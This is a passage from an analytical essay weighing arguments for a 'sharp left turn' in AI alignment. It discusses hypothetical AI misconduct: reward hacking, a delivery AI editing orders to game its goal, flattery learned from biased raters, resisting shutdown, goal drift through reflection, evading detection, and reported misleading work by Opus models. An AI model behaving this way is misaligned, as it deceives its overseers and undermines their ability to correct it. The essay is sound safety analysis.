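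## The argument restated with a designer in place of evolution

Like Pope, Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he still believes human history supports the sharp left turn. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025), he accepts evolution as an existence proof, meaning it shows that something can happen. He doesn't think it shows how likely a specific kind of AI training is to have a specific result, because "learning algorithms" is too broad a category. He considers the individual brain a closer counterpart to AI training.

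### From genome to training code

In the usual analogy, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent and humans to the trained network. Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that developers write to train an AI. Both specify a learner without containing what it will learn.

| Human case | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Genome | Training code |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training run |
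| Adult | Trained system, which keeps learning |
| Evolution | At most, an automated search for a few good settings |

Some earlier objections are weaker under this mapping. The genome's small size no longer matters, since training code is small too. Pope's point that ancient and modern people are separately trained brains also fits, because the mapping treats them as separate training runs of the same code. But AI developers write their code on purpose, while nobody wrote the genome, so Byrnes imagines a designer who wrote it.

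### The story of Ev

Ev is a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago, when real people already had roughly their present anatomy and intelligence. She wants each of them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them brains that can learn almost anything, and innate drives to steer the learning. Injuries hurt, so people learn to avoid them. A detector on the tongue makes sweet food rewarding, especially when people are hungry. She tests groups of humans in Africa and adjusts the design until they do well. Then she leaves them alone until 2025.

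When Ev returns, the drives still work, as Sotala emphasizes, but the results surprise her. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Others dislike the drives she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress their hunger. She meant the love of novelty to make people explore their surroundings, but it now keeps them indoors exploring video game worlds.

Byrnes points out that many inventions, from ice cream to fentanyl, stimulate a drive more directly than anything in ancient Africa did. He compares this to reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Individuals often resist such inventions, as Byrnes, for example, does not want to take cocaine, but cultures seem to drift toward them as their technology improves. He thinks technology has so far had little effect on the social drives behind people's most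 cherished values, though artificial companions may change that. An AI with similar social drives could go wrong in the same way.

The story avoids the dispute over what natural selection favours. Ev is fictional, so readers can give her any goal that would have led her to design the same humans. Byrnes needs to show only that a designer who knew every detail of the drives and the learning algorithm would still not have foreseen what people came to want. This conclusion is weaker than Soares's, because a designer might like an outcome she didn't foresee.

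### Three ingredients of autonomous learning

Ev's humans surprised her because they could learn autonomously, which means that they could keep improving without new data or correction from outside. Byrnes imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. He identifies three ingredients:

1. Generation: people produce new ideas and pass them on.
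2. Selection: they keep the ideas that are true or useful.
3. Open-ended accumulation: they build further ideas on the ones they kept.

Together these ingredients lead the learner to create its own distribution shift. People who understand metals can make ploughs, and ploughs lead to towns, where people face choices that no forager faced. Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and checks on each design after 5,000 generations. When one of them surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate. Occasionally the species itself is the cause, as when a burrowing animal alters the soil it lives in. No other species has changed its own circumstances as fast or as drastically as humans have.

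Byrnes also uses the list to answer Pope. He thinks Pope's explanation of the human leap covers only the first ingredient. A system that has read everything but cannot select and keep its own good ideas still needs people to do so, and may produce more and more nonsense without them. A system with all three ingredients could go as far beyond present knowledge as present knowledge is beyond that of ancient Egypt. So even if Pope is right about culture, AI may still have a major transition ahead. Byrnes also does not think the human leap was a one-time gain. If Ev left for another 100,000 years, he would expect her next surprise to be even greater.

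In a reply to a commenter, he distinguishes autonomous learning from ordinary AI progress. New language models are better than old ones because people supply more data and better training methods. AI systems taking over that work would be like early humans breeding more intelligent descendants. Instead, people with much the same brains went from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

Byrnes calls the arrival of autonomous learning the sharp left turn, but he would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years. He expects people to waste that time. His version therefore supports the generalization gap claim more than the suddenness claim.

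### Judging one's own ideas

Pope accepts that a system can learn autonomously in a given domain, but only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. He calls this a "generator-discriminator gap". The system can then produce many outputs, score them and train on the best. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes searching, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes a single multiplication. By contrast, judging a plan for a country's economy may be nearly as hard as devising one.

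An example with invented numbers shows why the quality of judgement matters so much. Suppose a learner generates 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good and 900 are bad, and accepts 90 percent of the good ones. If it also accepts 20 percent of the bad ones, it adds 90 good ideas and 180 bad ones to its knowledge. If it accepts only 5 percent of the bad ones, it adds 90 good and 45 bad. Assuming that a bad idea does as much harm as a good one does good, the learner gets worse over time in the first case and better in the second. It breaks even when it accepts 10 percent of the bad ideas. A small improvement in judgement can therefore turn decline into growth, although growth just past the break-even point is slow.

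In some domains, software can check results perfectly. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing against itself because it had a simulator that detected checkmate. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its programming language. Byrnes agrees that no such software exists for law, military strategy, moral philosophy or running a business.

He answers that people built all of mathematics without proof assistants. They relied on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Discernment works in any domain, and people who think about mathematics for years get better at it even though nobody gives them the answers. His example is Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics even though he felt clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily.

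Byrnes imagines a cynic objecting that the fields without a reliable external judge are the ones that have made no progress for fifty years. He sees some truth in this but considers it much too strong. The objection still weakens his claim that discernment works in any domain, because a strong sense that something is plausible can be wrong. Mathematicians also had a partial check, because they could read and refute each other's proofs. So their success is better evidence for discernment in mathematics than in moral philosophy.

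The disagreement affects how fast an AI could move beyond human knowledge. Pope expects that an AI would need a lot of new biological data to master bioengineering, and that people could count this data. Byrnes thinks data are only the fuel, while discernment is "the engine and steering wheel", because it takes discernment to judge which experiments are worth doing and what their results mean. In every science, some researchers have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Sometimes the necessary data are already in published papers, but nobody has analysed them well.

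### What a designer could do that Ev did not

An obvious objection to the story is that Ev lacks foresight, since anyone who builds a drive for sweetness into an inventive species should expect it to make sweets. Byrnes hopes that AI programmers will do better but gives two reasons for doubt. First, he thinks some prominent researchers already propose drives that would plainly make an AI seek power. Second, Ev's surprises look predictable partly because people know what happened, whereas an AI that can invent technologies will have options nobody has thought of.

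Developers can also test a system more thoroughly before they release it. Byrnes supports this but doubts that it can justify much confidence. He has observed many people, as well as his own mind, and still has very little idea what humanity will eventually do. Tests have a similar limit for an AI that is supposed to run a company, because it will be useful only if it keeps working out new things in new areas, and nobody can put those in the test beforehand.

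Supervision makes a bigger difference, because Ev stayed on Mount Olympus for 100,000 years, while developers can watch, inspect and correct their systems. Byrnes accepts that this could change the conclusion. If people take part in every round of generating and selecting ideas, they can say what they want each time a new option appears. As Beren Millidge argues, people can often judge an outcome that they would not know how to bring about. Byrnes replies that people stay involved today because current AI needs them to select and accumulate ideas, and that once a system can do this alone, keeping people involved will slow it down. He therefore regards plans to have AI do most alignment research as circular, since an AI able to do that would already have gone through the dangerous transition.

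An AI's good motives might also survive while it learns. A system designing proteins might apply all its inventiveness to proteins and none to finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Soares expects trouble because open-ended research requires a system to reflect on its own thinking, which may lead it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes thinks the outcome is neither safe by default nor hopeless.

Developers might also set the goal directly. Ev could not make people want genetic fitness, because nobody in her test environment had the concept. If an AI already understands what people mean by human flourishing, developers might be able to make that concept its goal. Byrnes leans towards pessimism about this, because the goal would have to withstand every new idea the AI comes up with. But he admits that there is no historical precedent, since Ev used a different method. The human case is therefore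 not evidence either way about whether this method would work.

### AI proofs of open problems

In January 2025, Byrnes said that publicly available AI did not have the three ingredients together "to any significant degree". He thought it could judge ideas fairly well but could not accumulate those judgements. A person who finds a mistake stops believing it, and the next edition of a textbook leaves it out, but a language model starts its next conversation with the same parameters. He added that, as far as he knew, AI had not yet autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture.

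That remark is now out of date. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, that OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, and that hundreds of further solutions followed in October. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is around 17 million lines of Lean, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026).

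According to Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting in which to try them on the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof derives from an older argument that uses multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated. It is hard to find an equivalent of multiplicity among whole numbers, so the two of them tried to imitate it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √*X* lifts for a sum of length *X*, or 1,000 lifts for a sum of length one million.

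Lean is an external judge of the kind Pope requires, so the proof does not show that AI can do without one. But Lean can only check a written argument. Claude suggested the chain of √*X* lifts, which is evidence of something like discernment, perhaps acquired by practising on problems with checkable answers. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improvements to AI itself. That would include much of engineering but not moral philosophy.

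Claude's judgement of its own work was less impressive a few months earlier. Anthropic had asked it to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and it found a different new result. Claude doubted the result at first and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The result was correct, and Claude helped to produce a Lean version. Caution about a surprising result is reasonable, but a system that cannot yet trust its own correct ideas still depends on others to select the good ones.

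A better test of discernment would use a field without a proof assistant. Researchers could give an AI and human experts the same open-ended questions about how to train AI systems. Each would choose experiments, the same program would run them, and the researchers would compare how much each learned from a given amount of computing power. If the AI learned more, that would support Byrnes's view that data alone do not determine the pace of learning, and count against the idea that AI lacks discernment outside domains where answers can be checked perfectly. However, experiments in AI research give clearer and faster answers than most decisions in law or politics.

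The proofs also affect whether people can remain part of the process. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. One exception may be an AI proof from October of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have unpacked that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Whatever counts as a proof, people can now be sure that a result is true before they understand why. This is harmless in mathematics, but supervisors who approve an AI's plans because of a test, without following the reasoning, are no longer clarifying what they want at each step.

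### Learning that lasts

Accumulation remains the weakest ingredient. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a disagreement about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, but Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observed in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) that the field still largely treated the problem as managing context, the text a model is currently processing.

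One way to do this is to let a model write notes and read them later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, but notes only help a model that can judge when to use them, and the paper describes one, Kimi K2.5, that kept mentioning a note about an apple when it was irrelevant. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that there is a deeper limit, because a model that learns from its context probably recombines concepts it already has, whereas changes to its parameters could give it new ones.

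Byrnes defends a strong form of this view in the discussion of his March 2026 post *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it could not build on what the books contain. A language model produces text in small pieces, and for each piece it passes the whole context through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes thinks there are too many such steps to fit into one pass. The model could write notes, but on the next pass it would understand them no better than the books. A human student would take weeks, but her brain would change as she read, so she might come to understand sentences that meant nothing to her at first.

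A commenter objected that notes can do more than this. On one pass, the model could work out part of an idea and write it down in a form that its early layers can absorb quickly on the next. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such notes and to detect when one isn't helping. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the notes amount to a few more pages of textbook. The commenter replied that no textbook author had tried to write for that particular model. Nobody had run the experiment, so the evidence was indirect. Byrnes pointed out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks.

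The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came eight months later and fits both views. Alpöge describes some of its ideas as new, but also says that it brings together an astounding amount of existing mathematics. If the proof mainly recombines existing ideas, Byrnes could still be right that language models cannot form deep new concepts. But such concepts would then be less necessary than his argument suggests, since a system unable to form them would have helped solve the most famous problem in mathematics. The commenter makes a similar point about AI research, where much progress may be possible with concepts that models learned in training.

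Accumulation can also happen outside any single model. Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. Published results served as the memory, as textbooks do for human scientists, and developers can train later models on them. People still ran the projects and the training. So the three ingredients now operate together to a significant degree in mathematics, though in a system that includes people. No model yet has all three by itself in every domain.

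Byrnes has not changed his basic view. In *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026), he attributes human intelligence to a learning algorithm centred on the cortex. He considers this algorithm different from language models and more powerful. He had expected a future advance to make autonomous learning possible in all domains. So far the ingredients of autonomous learning have arrived separately, and in mathematics first, which is more gradual than he expected. He could reply that the advance he has in mind has not happened yet.

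### One history, without evolution as the trainer

Showing that natural selection is nothing like gradient descent would not refute Byrnes's version. It still needs human history as evidence that a learner of fixed design can, through its own learning, end up far beyond the conditions in which anyone could have tested it, and that its drives can then lead to behaviour its designer would not have expected. Human history is only one case, and nobody was supervising the humans.

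Also, no single learner lived through the whole history. Over 100,000 years, thousands of generations died, and each new brain started again with the same innate drives. Byrnes says the right comparison for an AI is how a person's values change over decades, but most of Ev's surprises took far longer than a lifetime. An AI that learned continuously might drift further than any person, because nothing would return it to its starting point. It might also drift less, because it would keep its early values, whereas each new human generation forms its own.

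The comparison fits best if future AI learns from built-in rewards and makes lasting changes to what it knows, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. One of his commenters points out that the drives Ev gave humans were crude and few, while developers train language models on vast amounts of text about what people consider right and wrong. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace these models. Someone who expects language models to become the dangerous systems has less reason to think these models will surprise their developers as humans would have surprised Ev.

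## Reasons for the claim that use no biological example

Byrnes's story of Ev removes natural selection from the argument but still depends on what humans later did. Other reasons for expecting a generalization gap concern training and goals in general, so they apply to a program that plans deliveries as much as to a person. Yudkowsky and Soares sketched several of these reasons in 2022, alongside the evolutionary story. Critics have since found weaknesses in them unrelated to biology.

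### False beliefs and wrong goals

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that reality "hits back" at false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects. But training can correct a wrong goal only if the goal leads to worse behaviour on some training example, and many wrong goals never do.

Suppose a chain of pharmacies trains an AI in a simulator to plan deliveries. The AI falsely believes that lorries can cross a certain bridge, and this spoils 1 percent of its routes. If a flaw lowers the score in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that training penalizes it at least once in *n* cases is

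1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.01 and *n* at 1,000, the chance of a penalty is 0.99996. Now suppose the company wants medicines to reach patients, but the AI has come to want orders to be marked "delivered". The simulator marks an order only when the parcel arrives, so the same route always serves both goals. For this flaw *p* is zero, so the chance of a penalty is also zero, however many cases the AI practises on. Different actions serve the two goals only later, when the AI works with real software that lets it edit the orders.

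The formula also exposes a weakness in the argument, because it applies equally to beliefs and goals. A false belief about a bridge that no training route crosses also escapes correction, and a wrong goal that lowers the score in 1 percent of cases is penalized just as soon as a false belief that lowers it equally often. So the argument needs a further premise, that flaws in goals usually affect the training score less often than flaws in beliefs. This is plausible because a system uses the same picture of the world for nearly everything it does, so one mistake in it tends to cause errors in many tasks, while a wrong goal matters only where it leads to a different choice from the intended one. But whether the premise holds, and by how much, depends on what the developers put into the training.

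Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks with equal training scores can, like the two cow detectors, compute their answers in essentially different ways and so generalize differently. They conclude that standard tests can't show that a widely used, generally intelligent system is safe. This argument applies to skills as well as motives, so by itself it doesn't establish a gap between how the two generalize. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) applies the same worry to motives. It argues that developers need models that behave well for the right reasons, because a model can behave well for other reasons in the situations developers can check.

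One reply is that developers can add feedback about goals. The pharmacy chain could build editable orders into its simulator and penalize the AI for changing them. If a flaw appears in only one ordinary case in 100,000, testing a thousand ordinary cases has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it, but a developer who suspects the flaw can write cases in which it appears every time. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests training AI on decisions such as whether to evade human control and how to run the world if given the opportunity. It also warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system, which might learn to distinguish staged opportunities from real ones.

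Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that the central difficulty is that people can't safely and directly test whether they have succeeded in giving an AI safe motivations. Nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to seize power to see whether it declines. Developers often have more room to fail and try again with useful abilities, provided that the system is already safe.

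A penalty also doesn't determine which lesson the AI learns. After losing points for editing orders, the delivery AI might come to care about patients, or it might leave orders alone only when the software keeps a log. Yudkowsky expects mostly lessons of the second kind, local patches that would break in a far more intelligent system. Added feedback can therefore close much of the gap where developers can foresee a problem and stage it realistically. Yudkowsky's argument still applies to situations they can't stage, which include the most dangerous ones.

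### One set of skills, many goals

Soares also argues that many training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies these lessons, much as arithmetic underlies what happens when four people pool their apples and two people divide them. He calls good capabilities an "attractor well", a state that many kinds of training lead towards. But the well has "a free parameter", which is what the system uses its skills for. The delivery AI's skill at predicting traffic is as useful for getting the "delivered" mark as for helping patients. Practice at chess or chemistry might make the AI a better planner, but would not make it care more about patients.

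Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a relatively simple core and alignment does not. This could matter if training favours goals with short descriptions. Suppose that every extra bit of description halves the weight a goal receives. If the intended goal takes 20 bits more to describe than a rival, the rival starts with an advantage of 2^20, about a million to one. If both goals fit every training example perfectly, no amount of data changes those odds. The conclusion depends entirely on the description lengths, which nobody knows how to measure in a real network.

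Training text could make the intended goal much shorter to specify. A language model has to learn a great deal about what people value to predict what they write about promises, funerals and court cases. Once it has a concept of what people value, further training might only have to point to that concept. Developers have needed billions of words to teach a model language, but only thousands of human judgements to direct it to a task such as summarizing. On this view, alignment is a small addition to capabilities and should improve along with them.

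However, text also shortens the descriptions of many wrong goals. A model that understands what people value also understands what raters like to hear, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) points out that internet text includes depictions of humans losing control of malicious AI. A model can also know what its developers want without acting on it. So text may reduce the intended goal's 20-bit disadvantage to almost nothing, but whether the model learns that goal or a similar one still depends on later training.

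Probably not every skilled system has a goal in the sense Soares's argument requires, either. A program that simulates physics or designs chips can be extremely useful without pursuing anything in the wider world. Carlsmith suggests in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that current AI systems may behave well because of "a complex tangle of strange alien drives", and that more powerful systems might do so too. He compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but may still be reliable enough. This is a good answer to the claim that only exactly the right goal is safe. The comparison is weaker for an agent with a slightly wrong goal, because the agent searches for whatever that goal ranks highest, while a classifier does not search for images it will misclassify. The more capable the agent is, the more likely it is to find options that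 its training never covered.

Soares also claims that general skill will actively break some trained habits, especially accepting shutdown. Yudkowsky argues that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", so a system has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal. He compares training a capable system to accept shutdown with training a system that knows arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn the exception for the problems it practises on, but everything else it knows would push it towards the correct answer on new ones. Researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't seek it, and they did not find one.

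*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) weakens the comparison with arithmetic by suggesting that skill and accepting correction need not conflict as arithmetic conflicts with the answer 555. It describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version, meaning one that accepts changes made through an approved channel. An AI normally has a reason to resist a change if it expects to do worse afterwards by its present goal. The transformed goal instead scores each action by the reward the AI predicts it would get if it could prevent the change without any loss. The AI gains nothing by preventing the change, because its score is already calculated as if it had. It must also pursue this score without planning for later rewards. The method produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds (very simple simulated environments) and in language models that received the goal in a prompt. These results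 are far from showing that training would instil such a goal in a powerful system.

### What lowers the loss

The delivery example assumes that the intended goal and the wrong one score equally well. In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, Lucius Bushnaq (2026) argues that the intended goal often scores worse, because real training contains wrong labels, bugs and strategies that the developers never considered. General ability helps a system reduce its loss despite these problems, and often by exploiting them. For example, a model that learns to trick its grader has to become cleverer to do so. A model accidentally trained on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records will be worse at recalling the weather, but it may still end up knowing more and thinking better.

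Values don't have this advantage. Bushnaq imagines a model with something like human empathy that has to solve millions of calculus problems. It spends some of its time wondering whether this is a good use of its efforts, or whether its overseers think well of it. A less humanlike model that cares only about the next problem will score slightly higher, so training will favour it. Similarly, if raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, being sincere will lower a model's score.

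Such a bias can matter even if it is small. Suppose that raters compare an honest answer with a flattering one in each of 10,000 conversations. In 9,500 of them the two answers are the same. In the other 500 the user is mistaken, and raters choose the flattering answer 300 times and the honest one 200 times. With a million conversations, those counts would be 30,000 and 20,000. Collecting more ratings would help if the raters made only random mistakes, but a consistent preference for agreement becomes a clearer signal with more data. *AGI Ruin* makes the general point that the best prediction of what raters will say includes their regular errors.

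Unlike the delivery AI, the flattering model already misbehaves in training, but developers either don't recognize the misbehaviour or recognize it and mark it wrongly. A more careful rater could find this fault before the model's release, whereas no rater could have found the delivery AI's goal from its routes. The failure is still worse in one way, because training works against the intended goal instead of leaving it to chance.

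Some researchers object that this treats the training signal as a description of what the AI will want. In their view, the signal strengthens some habits of thought and weakens others. Suppose a model says that it hates dogs and later denies having said so. Penalizing the lie weakens whatever produced it. The model may become more honest even if its raters sometimes make mistakes and a perfectly dishonest model could have scored higher. Gradient descent changes an existing network in small steps rather than comparing every possible goal and picking the one that scores best, and a network that has learned from human text may start close to decent goals.

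This reply is valid but incomplete, and Bushnaq's description of goals outcompeting one another probably makes training sound more thorough than it is. Somebody still has to notice when the penalties are strengthening the wrong habits, which requires understanding what the model is doing. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* said that people could still understand what the models of its time were doing by reviewing their behavior directly. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 quite commonly produced extremely misleading work on very hard tasks. Bushnaq expects the problem to get worse as training relies more on long tasks that leave a model free to do unexpected things, because developers will find it harder to predict which goals will score well.

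The claim about general ability also has exceptions. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes mentions hearing that early models trained on problems with checkable answers improved on new scientific problems but became slightly worse at poetry. Still, many kinds of training will make a system more capable, whereas a developer who wants an honest system has to be careful about exactly what the training rewards.

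### Errors an agent has reason to repair

Bushnaq's other argument is about how an AI might change after training, or at least without its developers' help. Suppose an AI learns from badly chosen problems that logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2, but also learns the correct method, which it needs for the remaining digits. Asked for the natural logarithm of 50, which is about 3.912, it answers 2.912. If it then uses this number to model how a suspension bridge behaves in a storm, the results are wrong. The AI looks for the cause, checks the logarithm by raising *e* to the power 2.912, and gets 18.4 instead of 50. Next time it ignores its instinct about the first digit, even though nobody has retrained it.

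Suppose that training meant to make a model nice was slightly faulty, so that the model values both seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice the second desire in its own behaviour, but there is no equivalent of the failed bridge to show it that the desire is a mistake. Whether it keeps the desire depends on its other desires. It might decide to stop flattering people, stop being nice, or merge the two into a new trait that its developers would not recognize.

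This fills a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. A false belief about a bridge that no training route crossed would survive training, but when a real lorry gets stuck there, the delivery AI has a reason to correct its map, even if its only goal is the "delivered" mark. It has no such reason to correct its goal when it finds that it can edit the orders, because by the standard of that goal this is a useful discovery. So even if training left as many flaws in beliefs as in goals, the flaws in beliefs would tend to disappear with use.

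The contrast between capabilities and alignment is only approximate, though. An agent repairs the skills that serve its goals, if it can see that they are failing and can still think clearly enough to find out why. The delivery AI would not repair a habit of giving staff confusing explanations unless their confusion delayed its deliveries. Some errors of skill, such as a mistaken theory about how to bring up children, also take a very long time to show up. And while people are still supervising an AI, its goals do have an outside standard, because the supervisors can object and retrain it. The argument is strongest for an AI that works unsupervised towards results it can measure, and much weaker for one whose developers review its work every day.

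An AI with a well-chosen goal might also correct errors in that goal. If the delivery AI wanted to do whatever the pharmacy chain intends, a mistake about those intentions would be an ordinary false belief, which the AI would have a reason to find and correct. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed that a roughly corrigible agent would prefer to build successors that share its overseer's preferences more exactly than it does. Researchers call this a basin of attraction, meaning that an AI that starts near the right goal would move closer to it.

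Bushnaq accepts that an AI could want to value what its trainers want it to value, but replies that training would first have to give it that desire, cleanly enough for the desire to dominate its decisions. An AI that wants to do what the company intends, but wrongly thinks the company cares most about speed, will eventually learn better. An AI that wants the company to approve of what it does will also study the company closely, but it will use what it learns to get better at winning approval. Learning more about what the company intends won't make it want that instead.

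Jeremy Gillen criticizes the image of a basin of attraction in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He describes the idea as an abstract way of thinking about how engineers test a design, understand its problems and fix them. In a modest version, the AI truthfully reports flaws it has noticed but doesn't look for them, and people make the repairs. This requires less of the AI, but the goal no longer corrects itself. Repairs that involve large changes to the design might also move the next system out of the basin.

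Max Harms, an alignment researcher, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. Even an imperfectly corrigible AI might then be safe, since it could help people find its flaws. But he said in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed, and that there were no benchmarks or training runs. The possibility of a self-correcting goal refutes the claim that goals can never have the advantage that skills have. But no one has shown that ordinary training produces such a goal, and until someone does, Bushnaq's asymmetry is a reasonable default.

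### Research that changes its own aims

All these arguments are compatible with the possibility that an AI might leave training with good dispositions. Soares thinks open-ended research would unsettle those dispositions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, questioned him about this at length and wrote up the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

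They agree that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful, seeks things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and its own survival, and doesn't reliably avoid obviously unintended acts, such as building a bioweapon. They also agree that developers are likely to create such an AI if they mainly reward ambitious results that people could not achieve themselves. Such rewards teach the AI to seek resources, and to refrain from harm only where its overseers would notice.

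Karnofsky therefore proposed a milder case. Developers build a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, large enough to do important alignment research. They then use only about ten rounds of further training to make it imitate a researcher called Alice. Alice would not build a bioweapon, so a perfect imitation of her should be safe. Karnofsky reasoned that if even this plan had a 20 percent chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, people might get lucky with the first powerful systems. If the chance was 10 percent or less, they would need something much better.

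Soares expected that training a model to predict the actions of a researcher, Alice, would fail. The model would first learn surface patterns, for example that Alice's favourite colour is blue, or that when she finishes examining one neuron of a network she starts on another. These patterns would stop helping once she had examined every neuron and the plan contained no next step. To predict what she does then, the model would need general habits of working out what the research is for and of finding and removing obstacles. Without them, it would act aimlessly and perhaps examine the first neuron again. Soares thinks working out what the research is for is hard to separate from reconsidering one's goals. A person may set out to refocus a project and conclude that something else mattered all along. A model that keeps doing this could end up with goals that nobody chose, and developers can't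 simply remove the habit, because the research depends on it.

Predicting Alice's behavior would not force the model to learn her scruples. The model has to learn that she doesn't murder passers-by for their money, but someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world wouldn't do that either, because it would be a poor plan. The training text contains far fewer examples that separate real decency from prudence than examples of Alice's useful habits of thought, which appear in nearly everything people do.

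Karnofsky disagreed on two points. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI to avoid egregious acts, a much smaller task than teaching it everything people value. He also doubted that good research requires so much reflection. An AI might do excellent work on alignment even if it was foolish in many ways and never thought about what it wants. He considered this the more important disagreement, because an AI that does not reflect on its goals may never reach the strange situations in which its training would fail.

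Neither Soares nor Karnofsky could prove the point. Soares was about 85 percent confident, based on an imagined game in which one side names a way for the AI to go wrong and the other names training data that would have prevented it. He believed he would usually win. Karnofsky thought more careful work might justify about 70 percent, but did not trust that Soares had done it as well as Soares believed. Karnofsky also thought creative work happens without the kind of reflection Soares described.

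A later reviewer of the exchange noticed that both of Karnofsky's hopes rely on the imitation being imperfect. An exact copy of Alice would reflect on its goals if she does and might take drastic action where she would, and many people would abuse unlimited power. The imitation has to be good enough to do useful research but not good enough to be dangerous, and no one has shown that such a level of imitation exists. The reviewer still thought that neither side had a decisive case.

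Karnofsky suggested that Soares should change his mind if AI systems trained by roughly the methods of 2023 did alignment research as good as a respectable human paper, while remaining silly in other ways and showing few signs of reconciling their goals. Soares doubted that he and Karnofsky would agree on which research counted. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 is a partial test, since by Alpöge's account Claude supplied some of its ideas. But the problem had a fixed aim and a way to check the answer, so there was little need to ask what the work was for. Alignment research is less well defined, and Soares's argument applies mainly to work of that kind.

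The reviewer points out that reinforcement learning, which rewards results, has become much more important since 2023. Developers have therefore also moved away from the mild case and closer to the kind of training that Soares and Karnofsky both considered dangerous, which makes Karnofsky's objections less reassuring. With that kind of training, the problem arises even without reflection if the AI learns to avoid getting caught.

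### Removing the human illustrations

Most of these arguments originally came with a human example. Yudkowsky's argument about beliefs and goals doesn't depend on its hominid example. Bushnaq compares the logarithm and flattery examples with adrenaline and sex. People try to calm down before a mathematics test because panic no longer helps them, but they don't try to correct a desire for sex that no longer leads to children. The logarithm and flattery examples show the same contrast without biology.

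Soares's argument loses slightly more when the biological example is removed. Natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight, and he treats this as evidence that good capabilities are an attractor, which different optimization processes tend to reach. AI now provides better evidence, because networks first trained to predict text have become skilled at mathematics, programming and much else. This supports the claim that many kinds of training improve general skills, but it doesn't show that the same skills can serve different goals.

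Of these arguments, the one about research relies most on evidence about people, though it does not rely on evolution. Soares and Karnofsky disagree about whether discovery requires reflection, and both draw on what they know of human thinkers. Soares also says that societies that produce many radically new ideas tend to go through large cultural changes. If AI systems do research differently from people, this evidence may not apply to them.

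Without human evolution, none of these arguments has an example in which the whole process has happened. Bushnaq's model with the faulty logarithms is imaginary, and so is the model that cultivates dependent users. Humans, by contrast, did acquire powerful new abilities while keeping desires that their new knowledge gave them no reason to change. The arguments remain valid without that example, but their premises about how often training produces the wrong goals then need evidence from AI systems.

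### What the reasons leave out about speed

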